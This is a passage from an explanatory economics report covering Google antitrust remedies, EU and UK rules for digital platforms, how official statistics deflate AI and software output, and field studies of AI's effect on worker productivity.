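Mehta prohibited Google from requiring phone makers to take its search engine in order to get its app store. This practice, called tying, forces a customer who wants one product to take another with it. He also limited default contracts to one year, but refused to ban payments for defaults because that could badly hurt the companies that depend on the money.

Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the remedies in the Google search case fail to address the conduct at its centre because they don't ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. The Justice Department and the states are now asking the appeals court to ban these payments. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' complaint that Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with money from its past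 conduct. But if Apple kept Google as its default without being paid, a ban would save Google about $20 billion a year. The government's argument for a ban depends on Apple and others switching to rivals, or on Apple building its own search engine.

Another option is a choice screen, which asks people to pick a search engine when they set up a device. After Russia required one on Android phones in 2017, Yandex, a local search engine, went from about a third of Android searches to about half within two years. Similar screens on Android phones in the EU hardly changed Google's share. Yandex was already well known in Russia and good at searching in Russian, whereas many Europeans had no comparable alternative. Mehta declined to require choice screens, in part because he saw no proof that they increase competition among search engines.

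American agencies have also asked judges to break up large technology companies, so far without success. In September 2026, a Virginia judge ordered Google to open its advertising technology to competitors but refused to make the company sell any of it, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts no wins and three losses for the agencies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

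### Rules set in advance

Court cases take years, so the EU and Britain have also written rules that apply before anyone proves harm. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the Commission designates very large platforms as gatekeepers, mainly by their revenue or market value and their number of users. It doesn't have to define a market with a SSNIP test. Since March 2024, gatekeepers have had to follow a list of rules. For example, they may not rank their own services above rivals', and Apple has to allow other app stores on iPhones. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for breaking the rules.

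Early results are mixed. Some small browser makers gained users after Apple and Google began showing choice screens. Aloha told Reuters that its European users had increased by 250 percent in a month, though from a small base. Google also removed links to Google Maps from its European search pages. Pape and Rossi (2024), in *Is Competition Only One Click Away?*, found that people then searched for Google Maps more often, while rival map services gained little.

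Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act (2024) is more flexible. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decides whether a firm has "strategic market status" in an activity and, if so, writes rules for that firm. In October 2025 it gave Google this status in search, including AI-written answers but not the Gemini assistant. Tailored rules are less likely to ban something useful, but they take longer to write. The CMA proposed its first major requirements for Google in January 2026, including a way for publishers to keep their articles out of Google's AI answers.

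European regulators are also extending the rules to AI and cloud computing. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers even though they did not meet the usual thresholds. In January 2026, it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to Android features and which AI companies can obtain Google's search data.

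### Harm that does not appear in prices

People who think existing law is adequate can point to the Google case. Mehta found a monopoly in a free product under a law from 1890, using evidence about quality, data and investment. The Meta case also supports them in a way, because TikTok had become a strong competitor before any court intervened. Forcing Meta to sell Instagram might have been a remedy for a problem that no longer existed.

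Critics reply that courts recognise these harms only when somebody has measured them. The plaintiffs argued, for example, that Google could offer weaker privacy than DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, without losing users. Mehta was unconvinced because they could not show how much privacy a competitive market would provide, and because users might prefer better results. He may have been right, but a court could reach the same conclusion about a monopolist that really was collecting too much data. When the alleged harm is a high price, judges can at least compare that price with cost or with what rivals charge.

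The legal tests have adapted better than critics suggest, and the slow pace of cases has been the larger problem. Google began paying Apple in 2005 to be its exclusive default search engine, the US government sued in 2020, and the appeal is still undecided. By the time judges ruled on Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, the market had changed. Rules set in advance avoid this delay, but regulators have to guess which restrictions will help, and they seem to have guessed wrong with Google Maps. AI makes both problems worse because the leading models currently change within months, while Judge Mehta's order in the Google case will last six years.

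## How official statistics measure digital output and prices

Statisticians know roughly how much money goes to software, cloud computing and AI, because firms report their sales. Working out how much output that money bought is harder. For most products, statisticians divide spending by a price index, a measure of average price change, which they call a deflator when they use it this way:

real output = spending / price index

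If spending on chairs and the price of chairs both rise by 10 percent, real output hasn't changed.

Suppose firms spend the same amount on tokens in two periods while the price index falls by 48 percent, as Ramp's measure did between February and October 2026. Real purchases then rise by 92 percent, because 1/0.52 is about 1.92. But if the price of constant-quality tokens fell by 90 percent, real purchases rose tenfold. Spending is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the price index.

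An error in a price index also distorts measured productivity, because labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked. An index that overstates an industry's inflation by one percentage point understates its productivity growth by about one point. The resulting error in GDP growth is roughly the index error multiplied by the product's share of final spending. If that share is 2 percent and the index overstates the product's inflation by 20 points a year, measured GDP growth is about 0.4 points too low.

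### Comparing like with like

The simplest price index divides total spending by the number of units sold. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses such averages in its trade statistics only for products whose quality is the same over time and between suppliers. Tokens vary in quality, so they don't meet that condition. In an earlier example, customers moved from a $4 model to a 40-cent one, and the average price fell by 49 percent although neither model's price had changed. If total spending stayed the same, customers bought nearly twice as many tokens, but the value of their purchases at the old prices was unchanged. A deflator based on the average price would therefore show real purchases nearly doubling when they hadn't changed.

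An average price can also fail to reflect improvements in quality. The average price on OpenRouter barely moved in 2025 because customers kept switching to better models.

Statisticians try to follow the price of the same product from month to month. This works until the product disappears. If the old and new versions are on sale together, they often treat the price difference between them as the value of the difference in quality. But makers of closed AI models have usually kept a model at its launch price and then sold a better successor for about the same price. Statisticians using this method would treat the two versions as equally good and record no change in price, however much better the new one was.

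Hedonic methods estimate what buyers pay for each feature of a product. For AI models, a simple version is

ln p = a + b·q + d·t

where p is the price, q is a test score, and t is zero in the first year and one in the second. The coefficient b measures how price rises with the score, and d measures how the price of a given score changes over time. If b is 0.05, a model that scores ten points higher would normally cost e^0.5, or 1.65, times as much. If it costs the same as its predecessor, its quality-adjusted price is 39 percent lower.

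The answer depends on choosing measurable features that buyers care about. For example, an AI model's better score on a mathematics test may be worth nothing to a translator.

New goods are even harder to measure because they have no earlier price for comparison. Jerry Hausman, an economist at MIT, estimated in 1999 that the American consumer price index for telecommunications had overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because statisticians were slow to include mobile phones.

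Measured prices in telecommunications also depend heavily on the choice of unit. ESCoE's *Telecoms deflators* (2026), from a British research centre on economic statistics, reports that prices fell far faster than earlier official figures indicated. Dividing revenue by the amount of data customers use produces an enormous fall, but the thousandth gigabyte of video is probably worth less to a customer than the first few messages. Measuring AI prices per token raises the same problem.

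### Cloud prices

In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects most prices and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses them to calculate real GDP. *Preview of the 2023 Comprehensive Update of the National Economic Accounts* (McCulla, Turner and Mataloni, 2023) explains that the BLS indexes BEA used for cloud computing had mostly risen since 2016, while hedonic research found falling prices. BEA replaced them with a composite index that gives half the weight to BLS prices and half to quality-adjusted prices from 451 Research, a private data company.

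Suppose cloud spending grows by 20 percent in a year when the BLS index rises by 2 percent and the quality-adjusted index falls by 20 percent. Real output then grows by 18 percent using the BLS index, 50 percent using the quality-adjusted index, and 32 percent using the composite. The composite weights the two indexes equally as a compromise, but there is no reason in economic theory to expect the true price change to lie halfway between them.

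The underlying BLS figures still show little sign of falling prices. In BLS's *Producer Price Index by Commodity*, the index for hosting and related services was 124.2 in October 2026, 24 percent above its December 2008 level.

### A price index for AI

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) built a quality-adjusted price index for AI output. They tracked Demirer and colleagues' OpenRouter prices for the cheapest model in each test-score group from month to month. They combined the groups with a Fisher index, which averages two measures of price change, one weighted by purchases before the change and the other by purchases after it. A new group of top models enters the index only in its second month, because in its first month there is no earlier price to compare.

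The price per token at a given score fell by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens each year. But models' answers also became 2.2 times as long each year. After adjusting for this, Korinek and McKelvey found that the price fell by about 94 percent a year, so a dollar bought 16 times as much output.

One study estimates that American spending on AI computing grew by about 142 percent in 2025, to $219 billion. Dividing the part spent on inference by the study's price index gives a 39-fold increase in real inference output in one year. For training, the study used estimates that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two thirds a year, which gives nearly ninefold growth in real training output.

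These figures are best read as growth in what the machines could do on standard tests. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) notes that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users, so a 2,000 percent rise in quality-adjusted output need not mean an equal rise in value. The index also tracks the cheapest model in each group, while many customers pay several times more for a closed model with the same score.

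Korinek and McKelvey also had no direct figures for most of what they needed, so they assumed that half of all AI computing goes to inference and that sellers' margins stayed roughly constant. The second assumption looks doubtful given Anthropic's accounts. If margins rose, sales grew faster than spending on computing, and output grew even faster than they estimated.

No statistical agency publishes an index for AI models that comes close to replacing private data. In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) expect that BEA would need private data to measure price trends until government agencies collect prices for AI products.

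### Contracts or hours?

For many services, the main difficulty is deciding what to count. For example, a law firm might draft 100 contracts a year, spending 10 hours on each and charging $200 an hour. If AI halves the drafting time, the firm can keep its hourly rate, which halves the client's bill, or switch to a fixed fee of $2,000 per contract and keep the saving.

| | Before AI | After, hourly billing | After, fixed fee |
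|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Hours worked | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Revenue per hour | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| Price per contract | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Output deflated by revenue per hour | 1,000 hours | 500 hours | 500 hours |
| Output deflated by price per contract | 100 contracts | 100 contracts | 100 contracts |

Suppose a firm handles the same number of contracts in half the hours. If statisticians count contracts, measured productivity doubles. Deflating revenue by the hourly rate can never show a productivity gain because it defines output as hours worked, so in this case measured output halves and productivity is unchanged.

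If the firm charges a fixed fee, a statistician who uses the standard $200 rate from its price list would get the right answer by accident. Revenue is still $200,000, so measured output is unchanged and measured productivity doubles.

Counting contracts is better, but only if their quality stays the same. Lawyers might use the saved time to check each clause more carefully, or they might miss errors the AI introduced. Coyle and Poquiz argue for more emphasis on tasks and outcomes in economic statistics as AI spreads. For contracts, that could mean recording how many led to disputes, though disputes might take years to arise.

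Public services usually have no price. McCulla and colleagues note that BEA values the output of government and of non-profit institutions serving households by adding up the cost of staff, purchases and wear on equipment. If a benefits office uses AI to process the same 10,000 claims with half its staff, its measured output falls by almost half and its measured productivity hardly changes.

Britain measures the output of some public services directly, for example by counting pupils taught and patients treated. This makes productivity gains visible, but it can also exaggerate losses. In 2020, Britain recorded an unusually large fall in GDP partly because its statisticians counted the drop in lessons and operations, while many other countries valued the output of schools and hospitals mainly at cost.

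### When buying AI adds to GDP

GDP is the value of goods and services that reach their final users. It leaves out intermediate inputs, which firms use up in making something else, because the price of the final product already includes their cost. If a factory buys $20 of wood and sells a chair for $50, GDP rises by $50, of which $20 came from the timber industry and $30 from the factory.

Highfill and colleagues give the example of a software designer who pays $25 for three months' use of an AI coding tool and sells a custom program for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which the designer contributes $75. A person who spends $25 on a chatbot for personal use is a final user, so that purchase adds $25 to GDP.

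| A $25 purchase of AI | How statisticians record it | Direct effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A household subscribes to a domestic chatbot | Consumption | +$25 |
| A firm buys a three-month licence | Intermediate input | None |
| A firm buys a two-year licence from a domestic seller | Investment | +$25 |
| A foreign firm buys tokens | Export | +$25 |
| A household subscribes to a foreign chatbot | Consumption minus import | None |

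The licence rows follow the rule in ONS's *Data centres and the UK National Accounts* (2026) that software a firm licenses for more than a year is investment and software on a shorter licence is an intermediate input. Imported servers add to investment, but statisticians subtract them as imports when calculating GDP.

AI bought as an input can raise GDP indirectly. If a designer uses a $25 AI tool to write two $100 programs in the time one used to take, GDP rises by another $100. That gain appears in the designer's output, and Highfill and colleagues note that nobody can separate it from the rest of the designer's income.

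An error in token prices can therefore misstate each industry's productivity without changing GDP. Suppose the designer again spends $25 on AI and sells $100 of software, but token prices have fallen by 48 percent since last year. At last year's prices, the AI supplier has produced $48 of output and the designer has added $52. If the price index misses the fall, the figures are $25 and $75. GDP is $100 either way, but the mistake moves measured productivity from the AI industry to the software industry. It would distort GDP if households or foreign firms bought the tokens, or if the price index for the finished software were also wrong.

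If lawyers learn to draft documents in half the time and bill half as many hours, deflating their fees by the hourly rate hides their productivity gain. When the client is a manufacturer, the manufacturer looks more productive instead, because it seems to need half as much legal work to make the same goods. The gain disappears from the statistics if the client is a family having a will drawn up.

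### Software as investment

Official statistics count a program that a firm uses for several years as investment, as they would a machine. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) began treating software this way in 1999 and added research and development in 2013. In one example from Highfill and colleagues, a telecommunications company pays $100 for a custom AI program and therefore adds $100 to GDP. In another, the company writes the program itself, and BEA records $50 of research and $50 of software, again adding $100.

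In-house software has no sale price, so BEA values it at what it cost to produce, mostly the wages of programmers and similar staff. AI makes this method less reliable. If a bank used to spend $1 million on programmers for a project and can now do it with $500,000 of programmers and $50,000 of tokens, recorded investment falls by 45 percent for the same program. Real investment is measured correctly only if the price index for in-house software also falls by 45 percent. AI companies write most of their own software, so the problem is likely to be largest where AI has improved productivity most.

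Counting software as investment also affects total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that measured labour and capital don't explain. Investment adds to output in the year a firm makes it. In later years the software counts as capital, so statisticians attribute some of the firm's output to it. If they miss the investment, they understate output at first and later attribute the software's contribution to total factor productivity.

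### What the new international rules change

Countries follow a common manual for calculating GDP, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The 2025 edition treats data as an asset that firms produce and lists AI separately within computer software. Strassner explains in *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts* that the separate listing would let countries distinguish AI from other programs when that is useful. This change doesn't raise GDP, because AI was already counted as software.

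Counting data raises GDP. In a draft handbook, the UN Statistics Division defines data as information that is useful in production and that someone produces by observing events and recording them digitally. A supermarket's digital record of a shopper's walk through the store can be data, but the walk itself and a paper record of it are not.

Most firms keep the data they collect rather than sell it, so statisticians have to value it from the cost of collecting and organising it. BEA has tried this for the United States. In Santiago Calderón's *Toward Economics Statistics On*, counting such data as an asset raises average growth between 2002 and 2024 by 0.07 percentage points a year. A companion paper by Santiago Calderón, Samuels and Garner, *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S*, finds a much larger effect on what growth is attributed to, with the contribution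 of computing-related capital rising by about a third.

These figures are experimental, and cost may be a poor measure of the value of a non-rival asset, which a firm can use many times. A dataset that cost $1 million to collect might improve one product slightly or support a business worth billions, and the method would record the same investment in either case.

Britain still calculates GDP under the 2008 rules. The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* lists software and databases among the assets in the national accounts, but not raw data. ONS counts AI models as software investment but can't separate them from other software, and it has no official estimates of investment in data yet. Data centres are also hard to find in its figures because ONS classifies each business by its main activity, so a property company's investment in a data centre may appear under real estate.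 ONS plans a separate account, described in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, that would bring together AI activity from different industries while following the ordinary rules for GDP.

Highfill and Samuels (2026) confirm in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the American accounts have no line for AI either. In June, BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year.

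### Free services and GDP-B

A free search engine contributes to GDP mainly through advertising. Firms that buy advertisements treat them as an input and recover the cost in the prices of their products, so households pay for search when they buy shoes or insurance. But if the search engine becomes twice as useful and advertising revenue stays the same, GDP does not change.

In 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and three colleagues proposed an additional measure called GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits. It uses the economist John Hicks's old idea of treating a product that does not exist yet as if it were on sale at a price just high enough that nobody buys it. The product's launch then counts as a fall from that price to the actual one, which raises real consumption even if the product is free and nobody spends any money.

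"GDP-B: Accounting for the Value of New and Free Goods" estimated the effective fall in Facebook's price at its launch from how much people would need to be paid to give it up. It found that including this fall would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth after the launch, which is a lot for one website but small compared with normal growth of 2 or 3 percent.

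The same approach, applied to surveys of AI users, implies a consumer surplus of about $97 billion a year in 2024 and $172 billion a year in March 2026. The increase of $75 billion is about a quarter of one percent of American GDP, spread over roughly a year and a half. These estimates are rough because they rely on answers to hypothetical questions.

One objection to GDP-B is that GDP is supposed to measure production. Nadim Ahmad and Paul Schreyer, statisticians at the OECD, argued in 2016 that consumer surplus lies outside GDP's scope, however much it matters for welfare. GDP also excludes the surplus from tap water, for which people would pay far more than they do. This is a good reason to keep GDP-B separate from GDP, since tax revenue and debt payments depend on money that changes hands, but it is a weaker reason not to calculate GDP-B at all. The surplus from tap water hardly changes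 from year to year, so leaving it out does little harm to a measure of growth, whereas the surplus from a new free service can appear within a few years.

The values themselves are a bigger problem. Separate values for search, maps and email don't add up to the value of all three together, and much of the value people place on TikTok may come from avoiding the harm of being left out.

A more cautious method values free content at the cost of producing it, as if viewers earned it by watching advertisements. Leonard Nakamura, Jon Samuels and Rachel Soloveichik calculated in 2017 that this would raise measured American growth from 1.42 to 1.53 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. The increase was small partly because free online content replaced free print content. Their method stays close to ordinary accounting, but it leaves out the extra value of a service that is worth far more than it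 costs to make.

### Could bad measurement explain slow productivity growth?

American labour productivity grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by about 1.3 percent a year over the following decade. Smartphones, social networks and online video spread during that slower decade, so some economists suspected that part of the slowdown was a measurement error.

Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown in measured growth only if the amount of growth missed has increased. If official statistics miss one percentage point a year in both periods, measured growth falls from 2.8 to 1.3 percent and true growth falls from 3.8 to 2.3 percent, so both fall by 1.5 points.

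In 2016, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested whether measurement error explained the slowdown in US labour productivity growth after 2004. They found that official price indexes had understated the fall in prices of computers and related equipment. But the US made more of that equipment at home before 2004 than afterwards, so correcting the error added more to growth in the earlier period and made the slowdown slightly worse. They classed the benefits of free services such as Facebook as gains in what people do with their own time, and considered these gains real but too small to make up for the slower growth of market production.

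Chad Syverson (2017) found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much information technology a country produced or used. Without a 1.5-point drop in annual growth that lasted 11 years, output in 2015 would have been about 17 percent, or roughly $3 trillion, higher. Estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet were far smaller.

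He also showed that if digital industries make up 5 percent of GDP, statisticians would have to understate those industries' growth by 30 percentage points every year to miss 1.5 points of national growth.

Economists who replied to this work mostly argue that the statistics always miss a lot of growth. Martin Feldstein (2017) thought official methods captured so little of the value of new and better products that nobody could know the true rate of growth. When a better product from another firm replaces an old one, statisticians often assume that the old product's price would have changed in line with the prices of surviving products, which misses the improvement. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2019) estimated that this hid at least half a percentage point of American growth a year between 1983 and 2013. But the hidden growth did not increase nearly enough after 2004 to explain the slowdown.

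Korinek and McKelvey accept the conclusion of Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf and of Syverson, and don't claim that errors in measuring AI are already large enough to matter for GDP. They calculate that if all the quality improvement in AI had carried over into final products, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 percentage points higher in 2025. They offer this as an upper bound, though a very loose one, because a better answer to a lawyer's question doesn't produce a proportionate number of extra contracts.

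They think AI could become a larger problem for official statistics than the internet was. A better computer or a free website still needed a person's time to be useful, which limited how much growth the statistics could miss. AI may replace some of that labour. If it does, the most serious errors may come more from how statisticians measure the services AI helps to produce than from how they measure token prices. If statisticians still measure legal, administrative and government work by hours or cost, an economy in which AI does half of that work could become much more productive while the statistics barely change.

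## Studies of AI's effect on productivity

Workers in trials of AI often finish a task 15 or 20 percent faster, yet American productivity has been growing at a fairly ordinary rate. Both findings can be right, because the national figure also includes a lot of work done without AI. Suppose AI can help with tasks that make up 30 percent of the economy's costs, people use it for a fifth of those tasks, and it cuts the cost of each by 20 percent. The economy then saves 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.20, or 1.2 percent of its costs. If that takes three years, productivity growth rises by 0.4 percentage points a year over that period.

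In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would affect 4.6 percent of work, measured by its value, and save about 14.4 percent of its cost, for a total productivity gain of only 0.66 percent. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts his conclusion that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" with Erik Brynjolfsson's expectation of "massive productivity gains". Acemoglu's arithmetic is correct, but he took the savings from experiments with models from 2023 or earlier. If AI came to affect 40 percent of work and halved its cost, the same formula would give a gain of about 20 percent.

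### Customer service

The best-known study of AI in an ordinary workplace is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which follows 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. The company gave its agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents got it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who were still waiting.

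Customer support agents with the AI assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents gained the most, and those with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have the assistant. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the assistant learned the best agents' practices and spread them to everyone else, which would explain why the best agents gained little.

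*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen customer service agents. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, and agents could use, edit or ignore the text. The study therefore estimated the effect of having the assistant separately from the effect of using it. For example, if having it shortened the average chat by 3 percent and agents used it in 60 percent of chats, using it would shorten a chat by 5 percent.

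Agents with the assistant finished chats sooner and got better ratings from customers, but customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. Whether productivity rose as much as speed depends on whether output is counted in chats, satisfied customers or solved problems. Customers also wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures, which saved them some effort that no measure of the agents' output includes.

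Weaker agents again gained the most, but the top fifth received lower ratings, and more of their customers contacted support again. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat, so the assistant may have disrupted a routine that already worked.

Both studies examined old tools. Alibaba built its assistant in 2023, and the American company's was even older. The studies are good evidence that the same AI can help one worker and hinder another, but much weaker evidence of how much today's models help.

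### Software developers

In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers had expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24 percent, but tasks took about 20 percent longer with AI. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut the time by 20 percent.

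*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui and colleagues, combines three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers randomly given a coding assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Many of them knew their code less well than METR's volunteers did, so they had more to gain from suggestions. The experiments also counted finished pieces of work instead of timing them, and AI may encourage developers to hand in work in smaller pieces, which would raise the count.

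METR began a second trial in August 2025. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks in 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits in 4 percent less, but neither difference was statistically significant. METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some work without AI.

When developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up, a trial underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 25 percent, but if the developer withholds the five tasks that AI would speed up, the trial finds no saving. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had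 expected AI to shorten substantially.

Timing single tasks also became a poor measure of productivity once developers began running several AI agents at once, a problem METR noted in its progress report for February 2026. Suppose a developer who used to finish a task in 40 minutes now runs three agents side by side, each taking an hour to finish a task. Each task takes 50% longer, but the developer finishes three tasks an hour instead of one and a half.

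Surveys avoid the refusals but bring back the problem of mistaken beliefs. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The gap may arise because people use AI for many jobs that they would otherwise have skipped, which usually have little value.

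Respondents also thought AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, during the period when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be true. But METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between what the trial's participants believed and what it measured, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

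When AI speeds up one task, the whole job speeds up by less. If a developer spends 30 percent of the week writing code and AI doubles the speed of coding, the week's work takes 85 percent as long, so output per hour rises by about 18 percent. The firm also has to pay for the AI. If the AI saves $20 of a developer's time and uses $5 of tokens, the firm gains $15.

### What firms report

Estimates of the share of American businesses that use AI range from about 18 percent to 78 percent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026) reports the low figure, which comes from the Census Bureau's business survey for the end of 2025. Wells cites the high figure, which comes from a Stanford University report on 2024. AI use is very unlikely to have fallen that much between the two dates, so the samples and questions must differ.

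Whether a survey counts firms or workers can explain much of such a gap. For example, an economy might have 90 small firms with five workers each and ten large ones with 500 each. If nine firms of each size use AI, 18 percent of firms use it, but those firms employ 83 percent of the workers. A survey that reaches mostly large companies will get a result closer to 83 percent.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Wells cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 55 percent of Americans said in August 2025 that they used AI, but that figure includes people who ask a chatbot for recipes. An executive answering for a company may not know what employees do with their own accounts. Gowder notes that the Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025, so combining its older and newer figures would exaggerate or hide growth.

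Around the end of 2025, central banks and a university asked nearly 6,000 senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions about AI. According to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 69 percent of businesses said they used AI. But the survey's working paper, *Firm Data on AI*, found that more than 80 percent of firms had seen no effect from AI on either employment or productivity in the previous three years. On average, firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

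American executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) were more positive. They reported productivity gains already and expected larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services. Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow, and they measured smaller gains than the executives perceived. The gains seemed to come more from new products and higher demand than from lower costs, so a survey limited to cost savings may miss much of the effect.

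The consulting firm Bain asked nearly 1,000 companies about cost savings, and 40 percent had saved less than 10 percent, according to Axios. Bain's comment that "the value didn't arrive" is a gloomy reading of these answers. Up to 60 percent of the companies may have saved more, and a saving of 8 percent would be large if it applied to all of a company's costs but trivial if it applied to one small department.

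### The national figures

American businesses outside farming produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6 percent for the quarter alone, with 0.3 percent in manufacturing. Quarterly rates vary widely. Productivity grew at a 5.2 percent annual rate in the third quarter of 2025, so the yearly comparison starts from an unusually high level.

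Productivity estimates are also revised. Early in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked between spring 2024 and autumn 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. Together with a rise in the fourth quarter, this lifted average growth over the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. That 0.2-point change is half the size of the AI effect in the earlier example, so an effect of 0.4 points would be hard to detect. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 are first estimates and may be revised as well.

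Building data centres has affected the economy more visibly than using them. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated the effect with a model that the Federal Reserve uses for forecasting. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumed that three quarters of this went on imports, which don't count towards GDP, leaving about 0.3 percent of GDP. The stock market boom, which makes shareholders spend more, brought the total to 0.6 percent. If the building stopped and the share gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year.

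These effects come from spending on data centres and would be much the same if the centres went unused. Furman's calculation excludes productivity. He believes that AI has begun to raise it, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The spending has also raised some prices and has not yet lowered many others. Liberty Street Economics (2026) reports that six AI companies committed about $300 billion to investment in 2025, and that demand for parts such as memory chips was making consumer electronics more expensive.

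Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, agree that the effect on national productivity has been small. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think most of the increase came too early for generative AI to have caused it. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest models. A Federal Reserve note (2026) likewise found "limited signs of broad-based transformation" in data on output and jobs.

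### How markups enter growth accounting

Dividing output by hours requires no theory of how firms set prices, but explaining why the result rose does. Workers may have more machines, or firms may get more from the same workers and machines. Growth accounting separates the two:

output growth = e_K × capital growth + e_L × growth in hours + total factor productivity growth

Here e_K and e_L are output elasticities, the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more capital or labour. Nobody can observe them directly, so statisticians normally use each input's share of income, which relies on the factory model. A price-taking firm hires until one more hour of work brings in as much as it costs. If wages are 60 percent of revenue, 1 percent more labour costs 0.6 percent of revenue, so it must raise output by 0.6 percent. Under constant returns the two elasticities add up to 1, so capital's is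 0.4.

In *The Relation between Price and Marginal Cost in U.S. Industry* (1988), Robert Hall showed that the usual method of measuring productivity gives labour too little weight when price exceeds marginal cost. By the formula used earlier to estimate markups, labour's elasticity is the markup multiplied by labour's share of revenue. If that share is 0.6 and the markup is 1.25, the elasticity is 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for capital under constant returns. The usual method gives capital a weight of 0.4 because it assigns all revenue left after wages to capital, although half of that remainder is profit in this example.

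The next table applies both sets of weights to two booms in which technology does not change at all:

| | Growth in hours | Growth in capital | Output growth | Measured total factor productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms hire more workers | 4% | 0% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Firms buy more equipment | 0% | 10% | 2.5% | −1.5% |

Hall used the error that a hiring boom causes in measured total factor productivity to detect markups. A rise in military spending, for example, increases demand without improving technology. If markets were competitive and returns to scale constant, measured productivity wouldn't respond to that rise. Hall found that it did respond to such events in American industries, and concluded that many firms charged well above marginal cost.

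In an AI boom, strong demand can make technology appear to improve when it hasn't, and a rush to install chips can at the same time hide a real improvement. Statisticians could reduce the problem by estimating the cost of capital directly instead of counting profit as part of it. With constant returns to scale, each input's share of total cost equals its output elasticity, whatever the markup. But statisticians would have to decide what return investors in data centres require, and they would still have to assume constant returns to scale.

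Software is far from meeting that assumption. If the firm with the $10 million program doubled its sales from 495,000 copies to 990,000, its total costs would rise by less than 5 percent. Its measured productivity would almost double, even though the program had not changed. Economists don't know how large the correction should be for the whole economy, partly because they still disagree about the average markup.

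### The productivity J-curve

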